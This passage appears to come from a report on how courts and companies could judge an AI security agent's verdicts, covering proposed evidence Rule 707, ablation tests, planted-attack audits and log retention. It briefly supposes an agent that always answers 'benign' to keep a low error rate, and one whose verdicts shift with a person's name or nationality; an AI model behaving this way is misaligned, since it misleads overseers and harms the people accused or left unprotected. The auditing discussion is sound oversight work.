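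Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend it for the time being. It revised the draft and planned to consult technical and legal experts at a symposium in the autumn, its chair reported (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* dates the symposium to October 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule would not take effect for more than three years, even if it goes ahead. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider AI project.

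The revised draft would require a party to show that AI evidence rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that those methods were applied reliably to the case. An expert would normally have to explain how the system produced the evidence. According to the accompanying note, courts should ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output.

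The draft does not require proof of causal reliance. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, an expert may still describe its training and show through validation studies that it has a low error rate. An overall error rate would be a poor substitute for proof of causal reliance, because an agent that always answers "benign" is rarely wrong when attacks are rare. A defendant could argue that such an agent does not apply its method to the facts of the case, and re-runs with those facts changed would be good evidence of this.

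### Requirements for four uses of a report

No law or published standard sets different requirements for causal evidence depending on how someone will use an agent's report. The following scheme combines the research described so far, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Use | What the report and its records need | Test of causal reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a queue | Results on past cases, compared with simple rankings; a basic log | None for individual cases |
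| Closing a case | A completed route to "benign", fixed in advance; a log kept outside the agent's control; proof that the searches could have found an attack | Built into the software, with ablations on a sample of cases |
| Acting against a person | A completed route to the accusation; independent confirmation of the decisive records; the person's reply | Ablation and substitution on this case |
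| Auditing the agent | Saved runs that someone can restart, with a replay certificate | Ablation and contrary evidence on many cases, with and without new searches |

**Sorting a queue** requires the least from a report, because a person still reads every case and a mistake only causes delay. The simple rankings that Uetz and colleagues recommend for comparison take almost no resources to run. But if staff never reach the bottom of the queue, the agent is in effect closing the cases left there, and the stricter requirements for closing cases apply.

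**Closing a case** calls for more evidence because a closed case may never be reviewed. Testing each closure by ablation would take far too much computing. At 248 runs a case, the figure for the Lisbon login, a centre that closes 10,000 alerts a day would need almost 2.5 million runs a day. Fixed routes make the reported verdict depend on the evidence with much less computing. They mostly take staff time, because someone has to write and update rules for each kind of alert, and analysts have to examine every case that does not complete a route.

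Rules that are too strict could overwhelm those analysts. When Khosravi and Huo allowed an agent to report only the strongest conclusion or none, it reported a conclusion in 9.8% of the tasks that justified one of any strength. An intermediate verdict, such as "probably benign, read within a day", would reduce the pressure on the analysts.

The rules also have to cover searches that find nothing. Before "no forwarding rule found" can count towards closing a case, the company should create a forwarding rule in a test mailbox and confirm that the same query finds it. This takes a few queries each time the mail system or the agent's tools change.

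Someone also needs to check the closed alerts for missed attacks. If one closed alert in 1,000 is an attack, an analyst would have to review about 3,000 at random for a 95% chance of including at least one. At 1.8 minutes each, roughly the time Bono's analysts spent on a harmless email, that would take 90 hours, and the analyst might still not recognise the attack. Planting simulated attacks takes less work. If the agent catches all of 59 planted attacks, its miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048), but this is only weak evidence of how well it catches other kinds.

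**Before acting against a person**, an overseer should distinguish urgent, reversible steps from lasting ones. Locking d.hale's account for an hour while someone telephones can be reasonable on weak evidence, because waiting might let an intruder read more mail. Dismissing d.hale or going to the police should not rest on the agent's verdict at all. Before either of those steps, a person should examine the records, confirm the decisive ones from another source, and hear d.hale's explanation.

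If the records prove the case on their own, it matters less whether the agent relied on them. Causal tests are still useful because they can expose influences that do not appear in the report. An experimenter could change d.hale's name, nationality or job title throughout the record and measure whether the agent answers "malicious" more or less often. If it does, its verdict depends on something other than the conduct and should not count in the decision.

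A single case requires a modest amount of computing. If the model must read 5,000 tokens for each verdict, 248 verdicts require about 1.2 million tokens, as many as AIDA used on 34 ordinary alerts. The delay and staff time are bigger burdens, but an employer makes few such decisions.

**Auditing the agent** tests its general behaviour, so it requires many cases, including attacks. An auditor could use 288 starting points, as in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposed experiment, and compare four versions of each record: unedited, with the decisive item replaced by neutral text, with an irrelevant item replaced, and with contrary evidence. Running each version three times would produce 3,456 verdicts, not counting any runs in which the agent searches again. The company would have to repeat the audit whenever it changed the model, the instructions or the tools, because the old results might no longer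 apply.

Storage may be the harder problem. To restart a run, the auditor needs everything the model read, which in the Lisbon case includes private email. Zhao recommends that independent logs keep only the fields needed to test a claim, but those fields are not enough for a replay. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping cryptographic fingerprints for years and the contents for a shorter time. The fingerprints can later prove that a surviving copy is genuine, but they can't be used to re-run an agent. A company that deletes the contents after six months has six months to test whether the evidence caused the verdict, or less if the provider withdraws the model first.
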